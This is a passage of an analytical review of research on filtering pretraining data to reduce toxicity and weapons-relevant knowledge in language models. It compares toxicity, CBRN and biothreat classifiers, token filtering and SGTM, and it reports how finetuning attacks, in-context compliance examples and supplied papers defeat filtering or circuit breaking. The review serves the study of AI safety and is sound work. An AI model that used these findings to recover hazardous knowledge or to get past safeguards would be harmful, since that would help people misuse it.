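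The result is also weak evidence about filters that remove only seriously harmful text. Under the scoring rules, a page could get a 1 for the word "damn" or a passing reference to alcohol, and a 2 for a brief mention of politics or religion. Keeping only pages scored 0 therefore removes a lot of ordinary writing about adult life. Removing only the pages scored 4 or 5 would have been a better test of ordinary safety filtering, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained that way.

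The gains from the added material are larger and more credible. Rewritten pages lowered the attack success rate by about 10 points, and refusals and moral lessons lowered it by nearly 14 more. All three are examples of how to handle a harmful subject, so they may help simply because they train the model on the behaviour developers want. The gains don't show that the model needs the original abuse in its training data.

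In one part of the method, Maini and colleagues kept unsafe text in the pretraining data and inserted a special marker throughout it. When the finished model wrote an answer, they discarded the candidate continuations that it was most likely to follow with the marker. This reduced the attack success rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only during finetuning. A model apparently learns to connect the marker with unsafe text much more firmly if the two appear together from the start of training, which can't happen if a filter has removed the text.

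### A harm classifier without a trained model

*Towards Safer Pretraining*, by researchers at Microsoft, shows what a harm classifier's evaluation usually covers. It uses a GPT-4o prompt to separate pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, the prompt had a precision of 0.87, recall of 0.79 and F1 of 0.83. The researchers used about 250,000 of the three million web pages labelled with this prompt to train a small classifier called HarmFormer.

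HarmFormer's average F1 was 0.85, slightly higher than the prompt's, but the two figures aren't comparable. The prompt labelled HarmFormer's test pages, so HarmFormer got credit for copying the prompt's mistakes. Its F1 also varied widely by kind of harm, and was 0.91 for sexual content but 0.51 for hate and violence. On short texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset, which the prompt did not label, HarmFormer's F1 was 0.73.

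Most of its false positives were pages that reported a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it. These count the same as any other mistake in an F1 score. But if Maini and colleagues are right about rewriting, they may be among the worst pages to lose, because they already describe something harmful in a neutral context, as the rewritten pages were meant to do.

HarmFormer's evaluation doesn't show how much this matters, because the researchers did not train a language model on data it had filtered. They listed that as future work. They built a new test of toxic generation and ran it on six existing models, which wrote toxic text after 76% of toxic openings. But none of those models had been trained on data filtered by HarmFormer, so we can't use the results to judge the filter.

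### Later attacks on a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-finetuned models, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They tried several kinds of attack on 250 harmful requests and used a language model to judge whether each answer complied and whether it would have been useful.

The filtered model resisted attacks that finetuned it on harmful examples only slightly better than the unfiltered model did. It was much more vulnerable than the unfiltered model to attacks that put examples of compliance into the prompt. Both models were fairly resistant to the remaining attacks.

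These results fit the idea that filtering can leave a model poorly prepared for harmful requests, but they don't exactly match Maini and colleagues' result. Mathematics finetuning had made the filtered model more compliant than the unfiltered one, while deliberately harmful finetuning left it slightly less compliant. With only one model of each kind, either difference might be specific to these models.

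Post-training made the clearest difference. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful requests no longer produce their usual internal activations. This worked against the attacks, while filtering had offered little protection. They warned that the models were small and that the findings might not extend to much larger ones.

### Whether a model has to know a behaviour to avoid it

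Both studies start from the view that post-training mostly suppresses harmful behaviour without removing it. Gehman and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2020, that toxic examples might be especially memorable and therefore hard to unlearn. Li and colleagues concluded that a model should at least represent toxicity clearly, so that post-training has a definite target to suppress.

The DPO result is the best evidence for this. After DPO, the model trained with 4chan data was less toxic than the model trained only on C4, so the 4chan data seems to have helped DPO reduce toxicity that both models would have had anyway. If detoxification had only suppressed the distinctive style of 4chan posts, that could explain why the 4chan model's toxicity fell to the C4 model's level, but not why it fell further.

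But the advantage may depend on the detoxification method. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) sorts existing methods into those that update the model's weights, those that control word choice during generation, and those that steer the model's internal representations. Steering relies on the model's own representation of toxicity, so a clearer representation should help. A separate classifier that checks the output doesn't use that representation, so it doesn't need it to be clear.

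Welbl and colleagues' 2021 results support this distinction. When they used a separate classifier to choose among a model's outputs, the model that was less toxic before this screening was also less toxic after it. A developer who plans to screen outputs this way has much less reason to keep toxic text in the corpus than one who plans to rely on DPO.

Anyone who has a copy of the finished model's weights can turn steering off, which would return the 4chan model to a Toxigen score of 49.5, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that overrode DPO, too, by shifting a model's internal representations. Their own attacks changed only the prompt, so they don't show which model would better resist finetuning.

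The effect of model size is also uncertain. In the formula for the tiny model, doubling the dimensions from four to eight while keeping 12 features would halve the minimum overlap, from 0.43 to 0.21. A larger language model has more dimensions, but it also learns more concepts, so we can't tell from the formula whether toxicity would be more or less crowded.

A larger model also sees far more text. Li and colleagues' models trained on at most 26 billion tokens, of which 4chan supplied under 6 billion. Suppose a developer filters a corpus of 10 trillion tokens so thoroughly that only 0.1% of what remains is toxic. That would still leave about 10 billion tokens of toxic text, which may be enough if a model needs a certain number of examples to learn what toxicity is. But if toxicity has to make up a certain share of the data, as the experiment with Markov chains suggests, the filter could still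 cause the problem that Li and colleagues describe. Maini and colleagues' models offer a partial check, since a released version, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, trained on 600 billion tokens according to its model card. Filtering alone didn't help at that scale either, but the models were still small, and the filter was so broad that it is hard to separate the effect of losing toxic text from the effect of losing everything else it removed.

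O'Brien and colleagues narrowed the explanation, suspecting that exposure to bad text helps only with propensities, such as writing insults or going along with harmful requests. These behaviours require little precise information, and a few examples in a prompt can be enough to bring them out. They expected filtering to work better against scientific facts that appear in only a small part of the corpus.

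## 2025: the first weapons-hazard filters scored both ways

In August 2025, two groups published tests of filters for weapons-relevant knowledge. Both scored their filters on labelled documents and trained models on the filtered data. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues found that a filter stopped working when they added their most accurate classifier to it. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, expected filtering to suit this kind of content best. They found that a crude blocklist removed about as much knowledge as a more careful filter, although roughly half the documents the blocklist flagged in tests were harmless.

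### Anthropic's six classifiers

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of recognising text about CBRN weapons. Two relied on a "constitution", a written description of the content to flag. One prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model, to judge each document against the description. The other finetuned a much smaller model on labelled examples. Two more methods used a "canary" model that specialised in harmful CBRN text, either through finetuning or through examples in its prompt. If the canary predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document is probably about weapons. The fifth method was a fastText classifier, and the sixth scored each document by the density of names from a list of dangerous entities.

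They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A "helpful-only" version of the same model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The prompted classifier separated the two sets best, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the finetuned classifier at 0.94. The researchers didn't score the entity search, because they had designed it to catch only part of the harmful material.

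Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the finetuned classifier for the main scan. They tested it alone, with the entity search as a parallel way to flag documents, and with the prompted classifier, a combination they called a two-step filter. For each comparison, they trained one model from scratch on unfiltered data and another on filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents, which rules out a smaller corpus as the cause of any difference.

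The finetuned classifier alone lowered the model's WMDP score, and adding the entity search did not consistently improve on this. Models trained on the two-step filter's output scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data, even though that filter included the classifier with the highest F1.

Chen and colleagues suspected a distribution shift, meaning that the corpus documents differed from the test documents. This is plausible because every test document was a language model's answer to an exam question, while a pretraining corpus contains journal articles, forum threads and news. They also suggested that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt, which would favour a classifier that learns from labelled examples.

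But this isn't clear evidence that a better classifier produces a worse model. Chen and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.96 for the prompted classifier alone and gave no F1 for the two-step filter. They also didn't train a model on data filtered only by the prompted classifier.

The combination may also have failed for a simpler reason. If the prompted classifier reviewed only the documents that the finetuned one had flagged, as "two-step" suggests, then at any given threshold it could only return flagged documents to the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the finetuned classifier catches 80% of the hazardous documents and the prompted classifier confirms half of those. The filter's recall would be only 40%, so even a very precise filter would leave most of the hazardous text in place. The WMDP score would stay close to the unfiltered model's and could be slightly higher by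 chance.

The failure is more surprising because the harmful test documents were answers to WMDP questions, and the trained models then had to answer WMDP questions. We would expect a classifier that recognises such answers to be unusually good at lowering WMDP scores.

Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged documents and found that the documents matched the content they wanted to remove. This was a useful check on precision, but it couldn't show what the filter had missed.

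### What a 33% reduction means

Chen and colleagues chose the finetuned classifier alone as their filter. Their main result is that it reduced harmful knowledge by 33% "relative" to chance. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Since random guessing scores 25%, they counted only the part above that:

$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

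The filtered model lost about 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, which amounts to about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions. The relative loss is large because the unfiltered model scored not far above guessing. If the margin of 0.4 points is a standard error, the relative reduction could plausibly be from 22% to 44%. Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported this figure for one of them, which may make the filter look slightly more effective than it is.

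The figure could also understate how much knowledge the filter removed, because some WMDP answers are guessable. O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the answer choices from the biology questions without the questions themselves. For 405 of the 1,273 questions, all three models picked the right answer. We shouldn't expect filtering to remove this skill. If guessing accounted for three of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points, and the filtered model guessed just as well, the filter removed about half of the knowledge.

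At this threshold, the filter caused no significant drop in any of the harmless abilities that Chen and colleagues measured: general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, mathematics, prose and code. Chemistry and biology fell most when the filter was too strict, as we would expect if the harmless text it removed by mistake resembled the hazardous text. The mathematics results were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

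### A blocklist with a second opinion

O'Brien and colleagues focused on biology and built their blocklist from 15,231 papers experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats. A language model extracted the technical terms from each paper, then kept only those connected to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, and the blocklist flagged any document that contained at least two of them.

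The blocklist had high recall but low precision on the two labelled test sets, which gave it F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.61. A developer who wanted a high F1 would have looked for a better filter. O'Brien and colleagues had an obvious candidate in ModernBERT, a small text classifier they finetuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. In their two-stage filter, ModernBERT checked every document the blocklist flagged and restored those it classified as safe. They used the lower of its two thresholds, 0.0105, so it restored a document only if it estimated almost no chance that the document was hazardous.

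The second stage can only lower recall, since it never adds to the documents removed, but it should raise precision. In the annealing data, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, nearly twice as many as the two-stage filter.

O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model for each combination of these two filters across the two stages of training. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, with a little text repeated in the filtered models' data to replace what was removed. They also released a model trained with an "extra weak" filter, which is the two-stage filter at the higher threshold, 0.5. It removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The model's results appear in the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*.

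Two tests measured knowledge related to biological threats. The multiple-choice test used the 868 WMDP biology questions that were left after removing the 405 guessable ones. The cloze test used 1,076 WMDP questions. For each question, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer without seeing the others, and took the most probable as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both. General ability is the average score on MMLU, LAMBADA, and the common-sense tests PIQA and HellaSwag.

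| Filter in main pretraining | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% | 44.9% |
| Extra weak | Extra weak | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% | 44.1% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% | 43.2% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% | 43.9% |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% | 44.8% |
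| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% | 43.2% |

All the filters reduced the knowledge they were meant to reduce. For the four combinations of the blocklist and the two-stage filter, multiple-choice accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, and cloze accuracy fell by 10 to 12, to about the level of guessing. These falls are too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. Using the blocklist throughout cut the above-chance score on the full set of WMDP biology questions by 46%. Chen and colleagues, who used the same measure, reported a 33% cut for their own filter. The models and questions differed, so this comparison doesn't show that the blocklist was the better filter.

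The four combinations can't be ranked with any confidence. The one with the lowest multiple-choice score had the highest cloze score. With this many questions, each multiple-choice score has a standard error of about 1.6 points and each cloze score about 1.3, so gaps of two or three points could easily be noise. Each combination also had only one model. The unfiltered model's own multiple-choice score varies between parts of the paper, from 42.97% to 43.55%.

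EleutherAI's model card also gives scores from before annealing, which are easier to compare because each filtered model had been through only one filter. The unfiltered model scored 38.3% on multiple choice and 36.1% on the cloze test. The model filtered with the blocklist alone scored 33.3% and 25.7%, and the model filtered in two stages scored 33.5% and 24.7%. The second stage almost certainly improved the filter's precision, and probably its F1 too, but the two filtered models scored about the same.

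### What a stricter threshold added

The extra weak filter removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the blocklist but achieved roughly 60% of the blocklist's reduction on each test. Most of what the models would have learned about these topics seems to come from a small number of documents that a classifier can identify with confidence.

Removing more documents still helped. The extra weak filter and the ordinary two-stage filter used the same blocklist and classifier and differed only in the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 reduced the cloze score from 29.4% to 25.7% and the multiple-choice score from 38.0% to 35.3%. Each difference might be due to chance, but both scores fell, and the blocklist's cloze score was even lower.

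A developer who tuned the threshold for F1 might well have removed too few documents, because F1 penalises the over-filtering that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately accepted. In *DETER*'s medical example, the threshold with the highest F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus.

### The cost of low precision

The blocklist's many false positives did surprisingly little damage. Without LAMBADA, the general averages for all six models in the table fall between 58.3% and 59.2%. With LAMBADA included, some filtered models appear better than the unfiltered one, mostly because of their LAMBADA scores, which ranged from 46.9% to 54.1% across the table and were unstable in these experiments. The scores rose by eight to ten points when O'Brien and colleagues gave two of the models some extra training on multiple-choice questions, which have little to do with the test.

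Filtering lowered MMLU scores slightly. The two models whose annealing data went through the blocklist alone scored about 1.7 points below the unfiltered model, and those with the two-stage filter in annealing scored 0.1 and 1.0 points below it. We would expect false positives to hurt most in annealing, because academic text made up about 30% of that data and only part of that text was about dangerous biology. The researchers replaced the documents that the two-stage filter removed with biology-related ones that ModernBERT had approved, which may have limited the loss in those models. Some of the loss may have been intended, since MMLU includes questions on virology.

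O'Brien and colleagues concluded from these results that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That seems fair for the abilities they tested. They also warned that removing so much data could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't measure. A biologist who used one of these models might notice losses that wouldn't show up in an average score on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

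The two-stage filter made some obvious mistakes. The documents it removed from the annealing data included a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, and a forum discussion about protecting software from reverse engineering. ModernBERT reviewed all three and failed to restore them. Its low threshold made such errors likely, and losing these pages would hardly matter to a general-purpose model.

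### Why 98% recall did not bring the score down to chance

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how accurately their filters classified the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. Instead, they argued that recall must have been high because the trained models scored close to chance. Developers usually reason in the other direction, using document scores to predict how the model will behave.

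The argument is stronger for the cloze test than for the multiple-choice test. On the multiple-choice test, models trained with the four combinations scored 9 to 12 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. The blocklist had caught 98% of the unwanted documents in its own tests, so a developer who expected the model's knowledge to fall in proportion would have greatly overestimated the drop.

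There are at least three possible reasons. The filters may have missed more documents in the web corpus than in the test sets, which were mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The models may have learned enough from harmless biology to work out or narrow down some answers. Or the models may still have been guessing, since removing the questions that three other models could all guess wouldn't remove every clue.

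One experiment supports the last explanation. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers on biological threats to include false information, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers. They hoped this would reduce the models' knowledge further, but it often raised the models' scores. False documents can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspected that the models had become familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

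Unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed the same.

The cloze test prevents models from getting clues by comparing the answer choices, but it is also harder for every model, so it may make the filters look too effective. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the multiple-choice questions and 46.3% on the cloze questions. A model could know a fair amount about a subject and still score close to 25% on the cloze test.

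Both studies also built or tested their filters with material closely related to the test they gave the models. The expert-labelled papers behind O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist came from a collection that included papers used to write the WMDP questions, so their filter was well suited to removing the information that WMDP covers. A developer filtering for real weapons knowledge would have to decide what counts as dangerous without labels that match the test so closely, and might get a smaller reduction for the same recall. O'Brien and colleagues chose WMDP partly because its questions are only a harmless proxy, which made it safer to publish their methods.

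### What the models could relearn or look up

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, the post-training method they also tried on Maini and colleagues' models. Circuit breaking lowered the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score to 29.5%, further than any filter did. A developer who tested the models only at that point would have preferred circuit breaking.

When the researchers finetuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the model with circuit breaking quickly regained its knowledge of biological threats, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. They then simulated an attacker by finetuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the expert-labelled papers. Circuit breaking also failed early in this test. The filtered models relearned some of the material, but after 10,000 training steps they still scored below the unfiltered model.

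This resistance is probably the best reason to filter a model whose weights the developer plans to release, since anyone can finetune such a model. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who can run 100 steps of finetuning can probably run thousands more. They thought good training data would be harder to get, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to create. Their own attack, though, used papers that somebody had already collected, and a future attacker might be able to do the same.

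Filtering didn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both finetuned the model and gave it the abstract.

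So filters with the same document scores could be adequate or inadequate depending on how people use the model. Even a filter that caught every dangerous document would leave a model that can read a dangerous paper and answer questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues saw this as an advantage for a developer who controls access to the model, since the developer could give trusted researchers a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

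### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to the gpt-oss documentation, the company aimed to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a study of how attackers might misuse gpt-oss, reports that OpenAI also reduced several biology-related datasets by about half.

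Halving a dataset is different from filtering it. If OpenAI halved the dataset at random, it removed harmless and hazardous documents in equal proportion, and any fact that appeared in many documents would probably remain. Random halving would reduce the model's knowledge of biology as a whole without keeping out any particular fact.

OpenAI also tested the resulting model's capabilities. According to the *gpt-oss model card*, the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI's safety advisers reached the same conclusion after the company finetuned the model as an attacker might. This test is more demanding than WMDP and addresses the question that matters for release. But it can't show how much the filter contributed, because an unfiltered model could also fall below the threshold if it weren't capable enough.

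O'Brien and colleagues had found only brief mentions of filtering from other developers. Chen and colleagues' post gave more detail about Anthropic's experiments. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for this kind of research. She attributed their secrecy about pretraining to competition and copyright concerns.

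## 2025 and 2026: how much labelling error knowledge removal tolerates

No filter catches everything, so a developer who wants to keep a subject out of a model needs to know how much of it the filter can miss. O'Brien and colleagues found that their blocklist missed about 2% of the target documents in their tests, but they didn't train models with a range of known miss rates. Two groups have since introduced labelling errors on purpose, using harmless subjects in place of weapons knowledge. In both studies, the first few errors undid a disproportionate share of the filter's effect.

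### Removing medicine but keeping biology

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model without damaging its knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Models this small can't show dangerous capabilities, but the largest can answer some medical questions.

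They compared removing whole documents with two ways of removing only the medical tokens inside them. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

To label individual tokens, the researchers found 600 internal features in Google's Gemma 2 9B that respond to medical text. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them. They trained a small classifier on these labels, and it had an F1 of 0.894 on test documents. Their document classifier, trained on labels from Claude Sonnet 4, had an F1 of 0.941.

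The token classifier made the better filter, although a developer comparing those two scores would have picked the document classifier. For the same loss of medical ability, the token classifier did less harm to the model's biology ability. The scores aren't comparable, because one is measured over tokens and the other over documents. A document can count as correctly classified even if half of it is about something else, and only about half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical. Medical text was also spread thinly across the rest of the corpus. Only 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, so even a perfect document classifier would have let a lot of medical text through.

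Rathi and Radford measured the effect by estimating how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the reduction was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal, and both figures grew with model size.

Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so these factors correspond to much smaller differences in loss. If loss were proportional to compute to the power of −0.1, an exponent invented for illustration, a 7,000-fold setback in compute would make loss 2.4 times as high, and a 30-fold setback would make it 1.4 times as high. The 7,000-fold figure also seems to involve some extrapolation, because the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, by the usual rule that compute grows with the square of model size.

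On two multiple-choice medical exams, models trained with either token or document filtering scored close to chance, so the exams barely distinguished the methods. Their written answers differed more. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, rated the token-filtered models correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model mentioned undercooked meat and food poisoning, and the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

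### What happened when the labels got worse

Rathi and Radford also compared models trained on data filtered by six token classifiers, whose F1 scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.86 on one set of labelled text. Each classifier removed exactly 20% of tokens. The more accurate classifiers generally produced better filters. This agrees with Reflection's comparison of its two quality classifiers, which also kept the labels and the amount of text removed constant. Under those conditions, a classifier's score does seem informative.

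They then made their best classifier worse by flipping its decisions at random. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$ and the chance of a flip is $r$, the error rate becomes

$$e = (1-a)(1-r) + a\,r$$

With $a = 0.89$, the error rate starts at 11%, and flipping a tenth of the decisions raises it to about 19%. Small increases from a low error rate made the filter much less effective at suppressing medical knowledge, but further increases made little difference once the rate was high.

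The flips went in both directions, so each noisy filter missed more medical tokens and also removed more harmless ones. The missed tokens almost certainly caused the weaker filtering, since losing random harmless text wouldn't help a model learn medicine. But the reported results don't separate the effects of the two kinds of error, and the error rate measures disagreement with labels that were themselves imperfect.

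Errors in the classifier's training labels did less damage. When Rathi and Radford labelled whole sentences or documents and gave every token inside the same label, the resulting token classifiers filtered only slightly worse. A classifier can average out some mistakes in its training examples, whereas mistakes in its final decisions directly affect what stays in the corpus. The image-text filters that Fang and colleagues trained on noisy captions were evidently an exception, because they couldn't average out the noise.

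Rathi and Radford suggested that a developer with a poor classifier could compensate by lowering the threshold, accepting many false positives to catch more of the text that should be removed. As models grew, those trained on heavily filtered text moved closer to the goal of knowing little medicine but much about other subjects. However, heavier filtering also worsened overall performance. The experiment varied the threshold of their best classifier, so it doesn't directly show that this would work with a poor one. If a classifier confidently scores some kinds of medical text as harmless, a lower threshold might still not catch them.

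### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Filtering out toxic text had sometimes made models harder to train to behave well afterwards, and Rathi and Radford checked whether filtering out medical text had the same effect. They finetuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering worked badly because the model trained with it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

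Rathi and Radford argue that a model that has seen very few medical words can recognise medicine by its unfamiliarity, so it easily learns to refuse when the words are strange. Toxicity is different, because a model trained without abuse has still seen most of the words that abusers use, in harmless contexts. A further test supports this explanation. Rathi and Radford trained probes on the activations of small models to distinguish medical text from other text, and neurology from infectious disease. Probes on the token-filtered models did about as well as those on the unfiltered model at the first task but much worse at the second.

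That would matter for a hazard filter because a developer might want a model to discuss vaccines but refuse questions about weapons, and a model equally unfamiliar with both subjects may not be able to tell them apart.

### Confining what the filter misses

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an alternative to filtering that tolerates missed documents. Instead of removing the target text, they trained a model to store what it learns from that text in a small set of parameters, which they then deleted. The method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), works as follows:

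1. Before training, the developer reserves a few parameters in every layer for the target subject. In the first experiment, these were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 other units.
2. A classifier sorts the corpus into text that is clearly on the target subject, text that clearly isn't, and everything else.
3. On target text, the model makes its predictions as usual, but training changes only the reserved parameters.
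4. On clearly harmless text, the reserved parameters are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
5. On everything else, training proceeds normally and can change any parameter.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero for good.

Target text that the classifier misses ends up in the fifth step, where nothing forces the model to store what it learns from that text in the reserved parameters. Shilov and colleagues expected this to happen anyway. Once the reserved parameters handle the subject, they contribute most to predictions about it, so training on more text about it should mostly adjust them. The researchers measured these adjustments and found that unlabelled target text changed the reserved parameters much more than the others.

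They first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters. The corpus consisted of simple children's stories in English and a Spanish translation of each. They hid a random share of the Spanish stories from the classifier and compared SGTM with ordinary filtering, in which the model trains on every story except the Spanish ones the classifier caught.

With ordinary filtering, the model's loss on Spanish fell quickly as soon as the filter missed a few stories, but with SGTM it fell much more slowly. When the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the SGTM model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. To match this, an ordinary filter could miss no more than about 0.13% of the Spanish text. This comparison may overstate SGTM's advantage, because the researchers did not apply a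 correction that they used elsewhere. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises its loss without showing how much Spanish it has lost.

SGTM's advantage over ordinary filtering disappeared when the classifier caught all the Spanish. SGTM also made the model worse at English. When the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish, the SGTM model's English was about as good as the ordinarily filtered model's had been four-fifths of the way through training.

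A second experiment used real labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. They gave each article a single topic, so an article labelled as medicine could still contain a lot of biology. A weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each model, as a share of the full training run.

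| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge because they spent the same compute on a narrower range of subjects.

Going from the weak filter to the strict one raised recall but barely reduced the model's knowledge of biology, and it badly damaged knowledge of related subjects. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It damaged the related subjects less than the strict filter did, but more than the weak one. Results were similar when the target was military history and warfare.

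These experiments were small, and their target subjects were far more common than weapons-relevant text is in a web corpus. Spanish made up about 60% of the tokens in the children's stories, and biology nearly 4% of Wikipedia. The researchers measured only loss, because models of this size can't answer questions like those in WMDP.

### Genome models and nearly perfect labels

Text classifiers make mistakes partly because a document can be about several things. A genome sequence, however, usually comes with a record of its organism, so a developer can exclude a group of organisms from the training data while making few labelling errors. This makes genome models a useful test of whether accurate exclusion is enough to remove knowledge.

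Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the model Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA from across all forms of life (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). They left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria.

They checked the result in two ways. First, they found that Evo 2 had high perplexity on the genomes of the excluded viruses. Second, they tested whether the probability Evo 2 gives to a mutated protein sequence tracks how well the protein works in laboratory measurements. It did for bacterial and human proteins, but they found no correlation for proteins from viruses that infect humans. So although the model had learned a great deal about proteins in general and the genomes of many other viruses, little of it carried over to the excluded viruses.

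Viral proteins might be harder to predict in any case, so a twin model trained with the missing viruses would show how much of this gap comes from the exclusion. Genomes are also easier to filter than text, because a virus's genome mostly appears in records of that virus, while a fact about it can turn up in a textbook, a news story and a forum post. Even accurate exclusion doesn't determine what a model can do after release. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, warns that additional data could plausibly increase their capabilities.

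### A rough leakage curve

Together, these experiments show roughly how a model's knowledge rises with the share of target text that the filter misses. They use measures too different to plot on one scale, but we can put the results in order.

| Share of target text missed | Experiment | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | Evo 2, excluded viruses | No correlation with how well viral proteins work |
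| 0% of articles labelled as biology | Wikipedia, weak filter | As much biology as an unfiltered model with 5% of the compute |
| 1%, at random | Children's stories, ordinary filter | More Spanish than with a perfect filter |
| About 2%, judging by test sets | O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist | Chance on the cloze test, but over half the above-chance score on multiple choice |
| 40%, all early in training | Medicine, late start to filtering | Filtering about a tenth as effective as from the start |
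| 100% | No filter | Everything the corpus could teach it |

The Spanish and medical experiments suggest that the curve is steepest near zero and flattens as the filter misses more. Ordinary learning curves have the same shape. Suppose a model's loss on the target subject depends on the share missed, $m$, as

$$L(m) = k\,m^{-\beta}$$

where $k$ is the loss with no filter. Every tenfold increase in $m$ then reduces the loss by the same proportion. With an invented $\beta$ of 0.1, the loss is $1.58k$ when the filter misses 1%, $1.26k$ at 10% and $k$ at 100%. More than half of the improvement between 1% and 100% has already happened by 10%. A developer who raised a filter's recall from 50% to 90% would therefore gain less than the numbers suggest, and one who raised it from 90% to 99% would gain more. The formula can't hold at zero, where it gives an infinite loss, because models also learn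 about a subject from text on other subjects, as the Wikipedia model did.

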